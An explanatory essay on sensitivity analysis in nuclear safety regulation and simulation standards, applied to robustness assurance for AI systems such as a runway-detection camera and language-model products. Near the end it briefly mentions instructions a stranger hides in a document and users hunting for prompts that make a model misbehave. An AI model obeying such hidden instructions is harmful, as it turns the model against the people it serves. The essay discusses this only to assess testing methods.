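Nuclear power has some of the most detailed rules. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks, water escapes from the reactor, and the fuel heats up until emergency cooling takes over. Operators can't test this on a working power station, so they simulate it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* limits the calculated temperature of the fuel's metal cladding to 2,200 °F (about 1,204 °C). It also limits the oxidation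 of the cladding and the amount of hydrogen produced.

The US rules date from 1974 and prescribe deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They are still in force as the Code of Federal Regulations' *ECCS Evaluation Models*, usually called Appendix K. The operator must normally assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power or more, that its fission products give off 20% more heat than a 1971 standard predicts, and that the emergency equipment has suffered its most damaging single failure. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Statistical Methods for ECCS Analysis*, this pessimism was meant to cover uncertainty in the data available at the time.

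Setting every input to its worst value works only if one knows which value is worst. When inputs interact, the worst value of one can depend on the others. Appendix K handles some of these cases by trial. While water refills the reactor, for example, the operator must assume that the coolant pumps are locked if that gives the hottest cladding, and otherwise that they turn freely. For the flow out of the broken pipe, the operator must try at least three values of a coefficient between 0.6 and 1.0. If the results suggest that the highest temperature occurs at a value below 0.6, the operator must extend the range. A Sobol index calculated over the original range could not show that the worst case was outside it.

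Appendix K also requires "appropriate sensitivity studies" of every model. These must cover how the simulation divides the reactor into cells, the phenomena assumed to dominate, and the parameter values over their applicable ranges. Where the results are sensitive to these choices, the operator must justify them. The text doesn't mention variance shares or specify whether to vary inputs together or one at a time.

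### Best estimate plus uncertainty

By the 1980s, researchers understood these accidents much better, so the NRC (1988) changed the rules. Operators may now use a realistic model instead if they estimate the uncertainty in its results and show "a high level of probability" of staying within the limits. This approach is called best estimate plus uncertainty. The regulation doesn't specify the probability, but the NRC's guidance sets it at 95% or more. Both approaches require sensitivity studies.

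Suppose the pessimistic calculation gives 2,150 °F, while the realistic one gives a best estimate of 1,700 °F and an upper bound of 1,950 °F. The realistic calculation leaves a margin of 250 °F below the 2,200 °F limit instead of 50 °F, but the operator has to justify every input distribution it uses. Adoption was slow, and in 2000 the NRC noted that most evaluations still relied on the pessimistic approach in Appendix K.

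A reactor simulation has too many uncertain quantities to study them all, so experts usually begin by ranking the physical phenomena. They go through the accident phase by phase, judge how strongly each phenomenon affects the cladding temperature, and record the results in a phenomena identification and ranking table. Analysts then give distributions to the parameters behind the highly ranked phenomena and often leave the others at their usual values. Sobol' likewise described using sensitivity to fix inputs that hardly matter, but here experts choose those inputs by judgement before anyone runs the model.

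The regulation requires operators to identify and assess uncertainties in the inputs, but it doesn't mention ranking tables. Experts who make these tables may overlook a phenomenon, or give low ranks to two phenomena that matter only in combination. Analysts can check for wrongly low ranks by varying the low-ranked parameters as well and calculating total indices. They can't check for overlooked phenomena this way, because a phenomenon missing from the model has no index.

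### Why 59 runs are enough

To find the upper bound, analysts often use a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941. They draw all the uncertain inputs at random from their distributions, run the model, and repeat. Let $q$ be the 95th percentile of the output, the temperature that 95% of such runs would stay below. Nobody knows $q$, but each run has a 95% chance of falling below it. The highest of $n$ independent results is below $q$ only if all $n$ are, which has probability $0.95^n$. So the highest result is at least as high as $q$ with probability

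$$1-0.95^n.$$

Since $0.95^{58}\approx0.051$ and $0.95^{59}\approx0.048$, 59 is the smallest number of runs that gives 95% confidence. If the highest of the 59 temperatures is below 2,200 °F, the operator can be 95% confident that the model would predict temperatures below 2,200 °F for at least 95% of accidents drawn from the same distributions. *Statistical Foundation for Decision Making in Nuclear Safety–Related Problems* (Sermer, Hoppe and colleagues, 2014) describes such methods as the most common way to meet this "95/95" standard.

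The number of runs needed to bound the temperature doesn't depend on how many inputs there are or how they interact, so an engineer can bound it without knowing which inputs drive it. By contrast, estimating first-order and total Sobol indices for 40 inputs with 1,000 draws takes 42,000 runs. The 59 runs used for the bound give only a crude ranking of the inputs. With so few runs, a correlation between an input and the output has to reach about 0.26 to be statistically significant, so an input that explains 5% of the variance could easily be missed.

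Checking all of the regulation's limits need not take more runs than checking one. If a run counts as a failure when it breaks any limit, 59 runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 5%. Finding upper bounds that hold jointly for three outputs takes more runs, and 124 are enough.

The bound varies between sets of runs. On average, the highest of 59 results lies at about the 98th percentile, so it tends to be pessimistic. The second highest of 93 results also gives 95% confidence and depends less on a single extreme run. The analyst must choose the number of runs in advance and keep the result. An analyst who ran three sets of 59 and reported the lowest of the three bounds would have a 14% chance of reporting one that was too low, instead of 5%.

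All of this holds only if the runs are drawn from the input distribution the system will face in use. If fog and night occur independently, each on 10% of journeys, the camera system that fails only in fog at night fails on 1% of journeys and has a 55% chance of completing 59 test journeys without a failure. If it does, engineers would correctly conclude that it fails on less than 5% of journeys. But the tests would not show that the failure rate rises to 25% if fog and night each become 50% likely.

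A bound on the failure probability can still be useful after a limited shift. If no combination of inputs becomes more than $c$ times as likely as before, no event does either, so a 5% bound becomes $5c$%. If $c$ is 2, the bound is 10%. In the camera example, foggy nights become 25 times as common, so the bound is a useless 125%.

Sermer, Weaver and colleagues, in *Using Statistical Inference for Decision Making in Best Estimate Analyses*, draw their random sample from a reactor's operating history rather than from postulated distributions. The history contains the combinations of conditions that actually occurred, so it reflects any correlations between them. But it can mislead if the reactor later runs differently.

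### What simulation standards ask

NASA wrote its standard for models and simulations partly in response to the investigation of the Columbia space shuttle accident. The current edition, *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), has 43 requirements, and each programme decides which apply. On sensitivity, it requires only a record of any analyses performed and a grade from 0 to 4 for "results robustness", meaning how thoroughly the sensitivities of the results are known.

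| Grade | Single inputs | Combinations of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |
| 1 | Estimated by analogy with similar problems | No requirement |
| 2 | Known for a few (under 20%) | Not known |
| 3 | Known for many (20% to 50%) | Known for some |
| 4 | Known for most (over 50%) | Known for many |

The two highest grades also require knowledge of many or most of the inputs to which the results are most sensitive. Interactions count only at these grades. The percentages in the table are guidelines for single inputs, not combinations, so it is unclear how many of the 190 pairs among 20 inputs an analyst should study to reach grade 4. NASA doesn't set a minimum grade, so a project could report a grade of 0 and still comply, although decision-makers would see it.

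NASA gives ANOVA as an example of a suitable analysis for the top grade on a separate uncertainty scale. But a footnote describes this ANOVA as the classical test for differences between the averages of several groups, not the functional ANOVA that produces Sobol indices.

Another requirement is closer to the problem of distribution shift. Users must either stay within the conditions in which others have checked the model, or attach a warning to the results that states which limit they exceeded, by how much, and what the consequences might be. For the formulas that predict when boiling stops cooling the fuel effectively, Appendix K similarly requires the computer program to check that conditions are within the range for which each formula was developed. These checks deal with inputs outside the support, which Sobol indices cannot do.

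The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has a standard for medical devices, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), known as V&V 40. Under this standard, the amount of evidence a model needs depends on how much a decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. A simulation that replaces a test on patients would need more evidence than one that helps a designer choose between prototypes. Slides from 2014, when ASME was drafting the standard, list three grades of sensitivity analysis as an example: none, an analysis of the inputs expected to be most important, and a comprehensive analysis of all inputs over their full range.

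### Environmental and policy models

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommends sensitivity analysis as one part of evaluating a model. EPA's *Training Module on the Evaluation of Best Modeling Practices* lists it alongside quality planning, peer review and corroboration (comparing the model with observations). The guidance behind the module dates from 2009.

The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox* (2025), written for officials who prepare and evaluate EU laws, has a section on uncertainty and sensitivity analysis. The Commission's *Sensitivity analysis of models* advises that the two analyses should ideally be done together. An input may account for 90% of the variance in a predicted cost, but this hardly matters if the prediction varies by only a few euros.

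More specialised guidance can leave the choice of method just as open. ITRC's *VI Model Sensitivity Analysis* (2026), from a coalition led by US states, covers models of how vapours seep from contaminated ground into buildings. It reports no agreed method for sensitivity analysis in the literature or in regulatory guidance, and no formula for classifying a sensitivity as high, medium or low. It recommends choosing cautious values for inputs that are both uncertain and sensitive. For example, if the soil type is unknown, assuming coarse sand gives the highest predicted indoor concentration.

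Even if a small change in an input would greatly change the output, the input adds little uncertainty when engineers know its value precisely. Sobol indices account for both the output's sensitivity to each input and the input's uncertainty. When the output is a weighted sum of independent inputs, each input's share of the output variance is proportional to its squared weight times its variance.

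### One input at a time

Where rules don't specify a method, many analysts vary one input at a time, returning each to its usual value before changing the next. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli et al., 2019) reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields. Of these papers, 34% varied one input at a time, 41% varied inputs together, and the rest had no sensitivity analysis or did not make the method clear. Only 7% used a clearly linear model. Among the 65 engineering papers, 38 varied inputs together and 16 varied them one at a time.

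According to the abstract, 42% of the papers failed to explore the inputs properly. The conclusion gives a range from just over 20% to 65%, depending partly on how many of the unclear models were linear. These are academic papers, so the figures may not apply to the safety analyses that companies submit to regulators.

An engineer who tested the camera system this way, starting from a clear day, would try fog and night separately and find no failures.

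Saltelli and Annoni's *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) introduced a geometric argument that shows how much of the input space is left out when inputs are changed one at a time. If the possible values of three inputs form a cube, changing one input at a time from the centre can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so every test point lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. The ball fills about half of the cube, but in ten dimensions it fills only 0.25% of the space. The test points cover even less than that, because they lie along ten lines inside the ball.

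The figure describes how much of the space is unexplored, not how wrong the conclusions are. In an additive model, the effect of one input never depends on the others, so sweeping each input across its whole range reveals the function completely. One-at-a-time analysis therefore fails to the extent that the model has interactions, and it cannot detect whether there are any.

Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why analysts still vary one input at a time. It is obvious which input caused a change in the output. Varying many inputs together is also more likely to make the model crash, although this helps to find errors in it. Some analysts may prefer not to know the full uncertainty, which can be inconveniently wide.

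### What the results are used for

A first-order index is the fraction of the output variance that would disappear, on average, if engineers knew the input exactly. Suppose the heat transfer between the fuel and its cladding has an index of 0.6. Measuring it perfectly would cut the variance by about 60% and the standard deviation by about 37%. In the earlier example, the upper bound would fall from 1,950 °F to about 1,858 °F, assuming the temperatures are normally distributed and the best estimate stays at 1,700 °F. Engineers can use this estimate to help decide whether the experiment is worth its cost, which *The future of sensitivity analysis* calls data worth assessment. If most of an input's effect comes through interactions, measuring that input alone may reduce the variance by much less.

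The usual assumption of 102% power under Appendix K allows for errors in the instruments that measure power. An operator who shows that the errors are smaller may assume a lower figure, though never less than 100%. With a measurement error of 0.5%, for example, the operator could assume 100.5%, which leaves some room to run the reactor at higher power.

Engineers also use sensitivity analysis to decide what to control and how much margin to keep. NASA (2026) explains in its handbook for the standard that sensitivity studies show how strictly a team must control operating conditions. The team may have margin to spare if the design is stable under small changes, but the affected parts need more attention if it is unstable. Perturbed-law indices, which show how the failure probability changes when an input's distribution does, can be more useful for these decisions than variance shares.

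After the original analysis, US reactor operators must still estimate how any change to the model, or any error they find in it, affects the cladding temperature. They must report effects of more than 50 °F within 30 days. If there are several changes, they add the absolute values of the effects, so one that raises the temperature by 30 °F and another that lowers it by 30 °F add up to 60 °F. Otherwise the two effects would cancel, and the total would not show that the model had changed.

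However, sensitivity analysis alone cannot establish safety. If a reactor's cladding reached 2,500 °F under every combination of inputs, its temperature would be completely insensitive to them but would always exceed the limit. The model may also be wrong. Saltelli and colleagues warn that even an apparently perfect analysis "is no assurance against error", because it measures the sensitivity of the model, not of the real system.

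For this reason, US reactor rules require comparisons with experiments. NASA's validation process similarly includes checking that the model responds to its inputs as the real system does. If tests show that cladding temperature depends strongly on reactor pressure, but the simulated temperature hardly changes with pressure, the low index for pressure is evidence against the model, not a reason to stop measuring pressure.

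## What could AI robustness assurance take from that practice?

US nuclear rules require operators to study how their safety calculations respond to changes in the inputs. The EU's AI Act, the draft international standard on testing neural networks, and the US draft guidance on AI in drug development all call for evidence of robustness, but none calls for this kind of study. The draft standard requires tests of combined conditions but gives no method for choosing the combinations. Sobol indices could help developers choose them.

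### What the rules ask for

The AI Act's robustness rule (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Developers must declare the level of accuracy and how they measured it. The rule does not define an appropriate level or prescribe a test.

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties when it took effect on 27 July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was that companies needed standards to turn the legal requirements into working procedures.

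Aviation will have its own rules. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave generative AI for later. In a paper for other aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says it wants evidence that includes robustness tests within the system's "declared operational domain". It suggests asking applicants whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how they will detect changes in the data after deployment.

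The industry standard for developing such systems is late. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have worked on it through a joint committee formed in 2019. Their 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the publication date. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

ISO/IEC 24029, the international standard on the robustness of neural networks, is more specific about tests. Its first part gives an overview of existing methods (ISO, 2021), and its second covers formal methods, which prove properties mathematically (ISO, 2023). The third part, on statistical methods, is still a draft (ISO, 2025). It would require developers to describe where the system will be used and the disturbances likely there, and to set limits, before testing, on how much performance may drop. They would measure the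 drop under each disturbance separately where possible, and then under "meaningful combinations of perturbations".

The draft also treats a change in the mix of cases as a robustness problem. In its example, the developers of a speech recogniser expect equal numbers of male and female speakers, but once it is in use, 80% of speakers are male. The draft does not explain how to decide which combinations of conditions are meaningful. Twelve conditions form 66 pairs and 220 triples, so developers need some way to choose. The draft uses the word "sensitivity" only for how much the output or the model's confidence changes when the input does.

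*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sets out seven steps for judging an AI model used in decisions about drugs. The first three define the question, the model's role in answering it, and the risk of a wrong decision. FDA adapted these three from V&V 40, the ASME engineering standard for simulations of medical devices. For the later evaluation, FDA asks for confidence intervals, estimates of uncertainty, and an explanation of how well the test data match the intended use. The draft uses "sensitivity" to mean recall, the share of true cases that a model finds.

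### An assurance argument for a runway camera

Suppose an airliner has a camera that finds the runway during the approach and shows the runway's position to the pilots. The camera fails if it doesn't detect the runway or reports a position too far off. The developer could build a case for approval in seven steps.

| Step | Evidence | What would block approval |
|---|---|---|
| List the operating conditions and their ranges | Where the camera should work, and how often conditions occur separately and together | A condition on the planned routes that is missing from the list |
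| Screen the conditions | A shorter list, with the measured effect of everything dropped | Too few simulated failures to justify dropping a condition |
| Estimate total indices of the error | A ranking of the remaining conditions | Simulated failures that do not match real ones |
| Test the strongest combinations | Failure rates from real approaches, with confidence intervals | A rate above the limit set in advance |
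| Repeat with other distributions of conditions | Predicted failure rates for other airports and seasons | A rate above the limit somewhere the airline plans to fly |
| Set limits on use | Rules for when pilots must ignore the camera | A rule that the crew has no means of following |
| Monitor the conditions that matter | Counts of conditions and failures in service | No way to find out when the camera was wrong |

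Aviation engineers call the list of conditions an operational design domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that this domain defines the conditions in which the learned component must work and guides the choice of training data. The developer of the runway camera might start with twelve conditions, including haze, the sun's position, water or snow on the runway, worn markings and vibration.

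Engineers can screen these conditions in groups. They simulate a set of approaches, redraw all the conditions they expect to matter little, and simulate the same approaches again. The earlier formula for one condition's total index also works for a group.

When the result is pass or fail, the total index $T$ of a group also gives the chance that redrawing the group changes the result. With a failure rate of $p$, this chance is

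$$2p(1-p)\,T.$$

If the camera fails on 0.9% of approaches and the group has a total index of 1%, redrawing the group changes the result about once in 5,600 approaches. A screening test with 1,000 pairs of simulated approaches would probably show no changes. The engineers therefore need many more runs or a graded measure, such as the error in the reported position in metres. A graded measure takes fewer runs, but its indices can differ from those of the failures, as they did in the earlier flood model.

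Suppose four conditions remain, which are independent and either present or absent. In most situations the camera fails on 0.1% of approaches. A low sun ahead dazzles it if the runway is wet, which adds 30 percentage points to the failure rate. Haze over worn markings adds 10. The failure rate is then

$$r=0.001+0.3\,x_{\text{sun}}\,x_{\text{wet}}+0.1\,x_{\text{haze}}\,x_{\text{worn}},$$

where each $x$ is 1 if the condition is present and 0 if it is absent. The table gives the total indices of this rate for the airline's present routes and for a dusty region where it might fly later.

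| Condition | Frequency, present routes | Total index | Frequency, dusty region | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun ahead | 10% | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| Wet runway | 20% | 73% | 2% | 8% |
| Haze | 10% | 9% | 50% | 66% |
| Worn markings | 20% | 8% | 60% | 53% |

The average failure rate on the present routes is 0.9%, but changing one condition at a time from a clear, dry day would never reveal a rate above 0.1%.

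These indices depend on simulated pictures, so the developer also needs evidence that the simulator is accurate. In a webinar on its separate guidance for physics-based simulations, FDA distinguishes verification, which checks that the software solves its equations correctly, from validation, which compares the results with real observations. The runway simulator needs both. Pictures that look right to a person may lack details the network relies on, so the developer should fly in some of the simulated conditions and check that the camera fails about as often as predicted.

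Suppose the developer can run 1,000 real test approaches. If they are a random sample, only about 20 will have a low sun and a wet runway, and the estimate of the overall failure rate will have a standard error of 0.30 percentage points. The standard error is smallest when the number of tests in each situation is proportional to the situation's frequency times the standard deviation of its pass/fail results. If the standard deviations are calculated from the simulated failure rates, the developer should run 198 tests with a low sun and a wet runway, 130 with haze and worn markings, 4 with both combinations, and 668 with neither. This reduces the standard error to 0.14 points. A random sample would need about 4,300 approaches to achieve the same.

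Two thirds of the tests still take place in ordinary conditions, because 96% of flights do. If the developer tested only the strongest combinations, nobody would find out whether the camera also fails for reasons missing from the simulator.

The next step is to change the distribution of conditions. If the low sun on the present routes occurred only when the runway was wet, with each condition as common as before, the failure rate would rise from 0.9% to 3.3%. The failure rate in the dusty region would be 3.2%, almost entirely because of haze and worn markings. An engineer might have dropped haze and worn markings earlier because neither had a total index above 10%. A simulator that always showed clear air and fresh markings would predict a failure rate of only 0.16% in the dusty region.

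Limits on use can remove much of this danger. If pilots ignore the camera when the sun is low and the runway is wet, they lose its help on 2% of approaches, and the failure rate on the others drops to 0.3%. A second limit, for haze over worn markings, lowers it to 0.1%. With both limits, the failure rate stays at 0.1% no matter how common the four conditions become, as long as the rate in ordinary conditions doesn't change. In the dusty region, though, the limits would exclude about 30% of approaches.

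Pilots can follow a limit only if they know when it applies. They can calculate the sun's position from the time, place and runway direction, and airports can report wet surfaces. For worn markings, someone would have to inspect each runway and decide how much wear is too much.

A failure rate of 0.1% may still be too high, and showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below even that takes 2,995 test approaches without a failure. Showing that it is below one in ten million takes about 30 million approaches. No flight test programme could provide that many, so a regulator would probably not let pilots rely on the camera alone. When a model lacks enough evidence, one option the FDA lists is to reduce the model's influence by adding other kinds of evidence. For the runway camera, this could mean comparing its output with satellite positioning and a radio landing aid. EASA likewise wants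 the amount of evidence to depend on the safety risk and on how much people rely on the system.

After approval, the airline should count combinations of conditions as well as single conditions. In the example where every low sun comes with a wet runway, approaches with both would rise from about 4 to 20 in 200 flights, while failures would rise from about 2 to 7. The change in conditions is easier to detect, and the airline can count them without knowing whether the camera was right.

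But it also has to check for failures, because a scratched lens or a new kind of runway paint could raise the failure rate while the listed conditions stay the same. ISO's draft would require developers to regularly collect data from actual use and apply the same performance limits to it as before approval.

### The case for borrowing the method

The main attraction is that a regulator can trace each limit to a named condition and a set of tests. Pilots can also act on a warning about low sun and a wet runway, which would be hard with a warning about the network's internal features.

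The method can also save a lot of testing. Twelve yes/no conditions have 4,096 combinations, and simulating 1,000 approaches for each would take about 4.1 million runs. Ranking the conditions by total index, with 10,000 base points in the radial design, takes 130,000 runs. The developer can then measure failure rates for combinations of the few conditions that matter.

Once the developer has a table of failure rates for each combination of conditions, they can allocate tests, predict the effect of a new mix of conditions and set limits without the sensitivity indices. The indices are most useful earlier, when there are too many combinations to measure.

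In Wan and Wang's tests, choosing combinations that had made other models fail worked much better than using pairwise covering arrays. A shared record of failures from other runway cameras would take less work than a new sensitivity analysis and might therefore be a better guide. None of the studies discussed here compared these two approaches directly.

### The case against

A reactor simulation has a written list of inputs, even if the list omits something important about the real reactor. A vision network's inputs are millions of pixels, and the operating conditions are labels people chose to describe the images. The network might respond to tyre marks, a new hangar or the colour of the grass, and no calculation over the original twelve conditions would reveal this.

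ISO's draft offers a partial answer. Developers can divide the intended environment into conditions, and they can also use failures in the field to find disturbances they had not thought of. The second approach works only after failures have happened, so it is a poor way to discover a dangerous condition unless the first flights have other safeguards. A large share of unexplained variance is also a sign that conditions are missing.

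Critics also object that rare failures contribute little variance. The runway example has a mild form of this problem.

| Source of failures on the present routes | Share of failures | Share of variance in the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun and wet runway | 67% | 90% |
| Haze and worn markings | 22% | 10% |
| Present in all conditions | 11% | 0% |

Variance depends on squared differences, so it gives extra weight to the combination with the highest failure rate. The failures that occur equally in all conditions add nothing to the variance, although they make up one ninth of all failures.

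The problem is worse if the rarest failure is also the most serious. Suppose the camera mistakes a taxiway for the runway once in 100,000 approaches. In an analysis of all failures together, this error would account for only about 0.1% of the variance. The developer should analyse it separately, but would need about ten million simulated approaches to observe 100 cases. ISO's draft mentions methods that produce rare failures more efficiently by concentrating the simulation on conditions where they are likely. These could make the analysis feasible, but only for failures that the simulator can reproduce.

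The last danger is treating a low index as a guarantee. With the same camera, haze had a total index of 9% on the present routes and 66% in the dusty region. Neither figure applies to inputs outside the support of the distribution used to compute it.

Under ISO's draft, developers should use other indirect measures of robustness, including one based on the curvature of a network's outputs, to compare models and not "in isolation as an absolute assessment". A similar rule would suit Sobol indices. They could help developers decide where to test, while approval would depend on measured failure rates. This would answer the objection about false guarantees and reduce the harm from ignoring rare failures, provided that some tests also cover conditions with low indices. It would not address conditions that nobody listed.

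### General-purpose language models

The runway argument depends on knowing what the camera is for. A general-purpose language model may translate a letter, write software or answer a medical question, and its users will find purposes that the developer never considered. Sobol indices require a list of inputs and a distribution over them, and neither has a natural choice for such a model. Even with an agreed list, a company that uses the model mainly to translate letters would get different indices from one that uses it mainly to write software, because their inputs would be distributed differently.

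A developer might classify requests by 30 languages, 50 subjects, ten types of document and five lengths. These give 75,000 combinations but only 2,750 pairs of values, so testing every pair is practical. The main obstacle is that the list omits whatever the developer didn't think of, such as instructions that a stranger has hidden in a document. Some users also search deliberately for requests that make the model misbehave, so the frequency of such requests in ordinary use is a poor guide to the risk.

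Analysing the words of a prompt, as SPEX does, requires no list of uses, but the results describe only that prompt. According to ISO's draft, analyses of which parts of an input influence the output are valid for one input at a time and can be hard to generalise when inputs have many dimensions.

Models that act in several steps are harder still to assess, because each action affects the next input, and the distribution of inputs therefore depends partly on the model. For these systems, ISO's draft advises using statistical tests of sequences only when the output space is small enough and the tests include enough sequences. A language model that chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from 50,000 possibilities has 2.5 billion possible two-token outputs.

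The approach is more promising for a specific product built on a language model. Suppose a company uses such a product to shortlist job applicants, which could count as high-risk under the AI Act. The developer can list conditions such as the layout, length and language of an application and test them in combination.

Layout is especially convenient to test because it should not affect the decision. Suppose the model shortlists 20% of applicants, and replacing only the layout with another chosen at random reverses the decision for 6% of applicants. The formula used for the runway camera gives layout a total index of about 19%. Since the correct value is zero, this index measures a fault, and the developer doesn't need to know which applicants deserved to be shortlisted. A large index for relevant work experience, however, may be entirely appropriate.

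The law also separates products from the models inside them. Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, while Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial tests. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems with the provisions on both. A developer could use the runway method to support a claim about the shortlisting tool, but would have to repeat the tests after replacing the underlying model. The results would not justify using the same model to write aircraft maintenance instructions.
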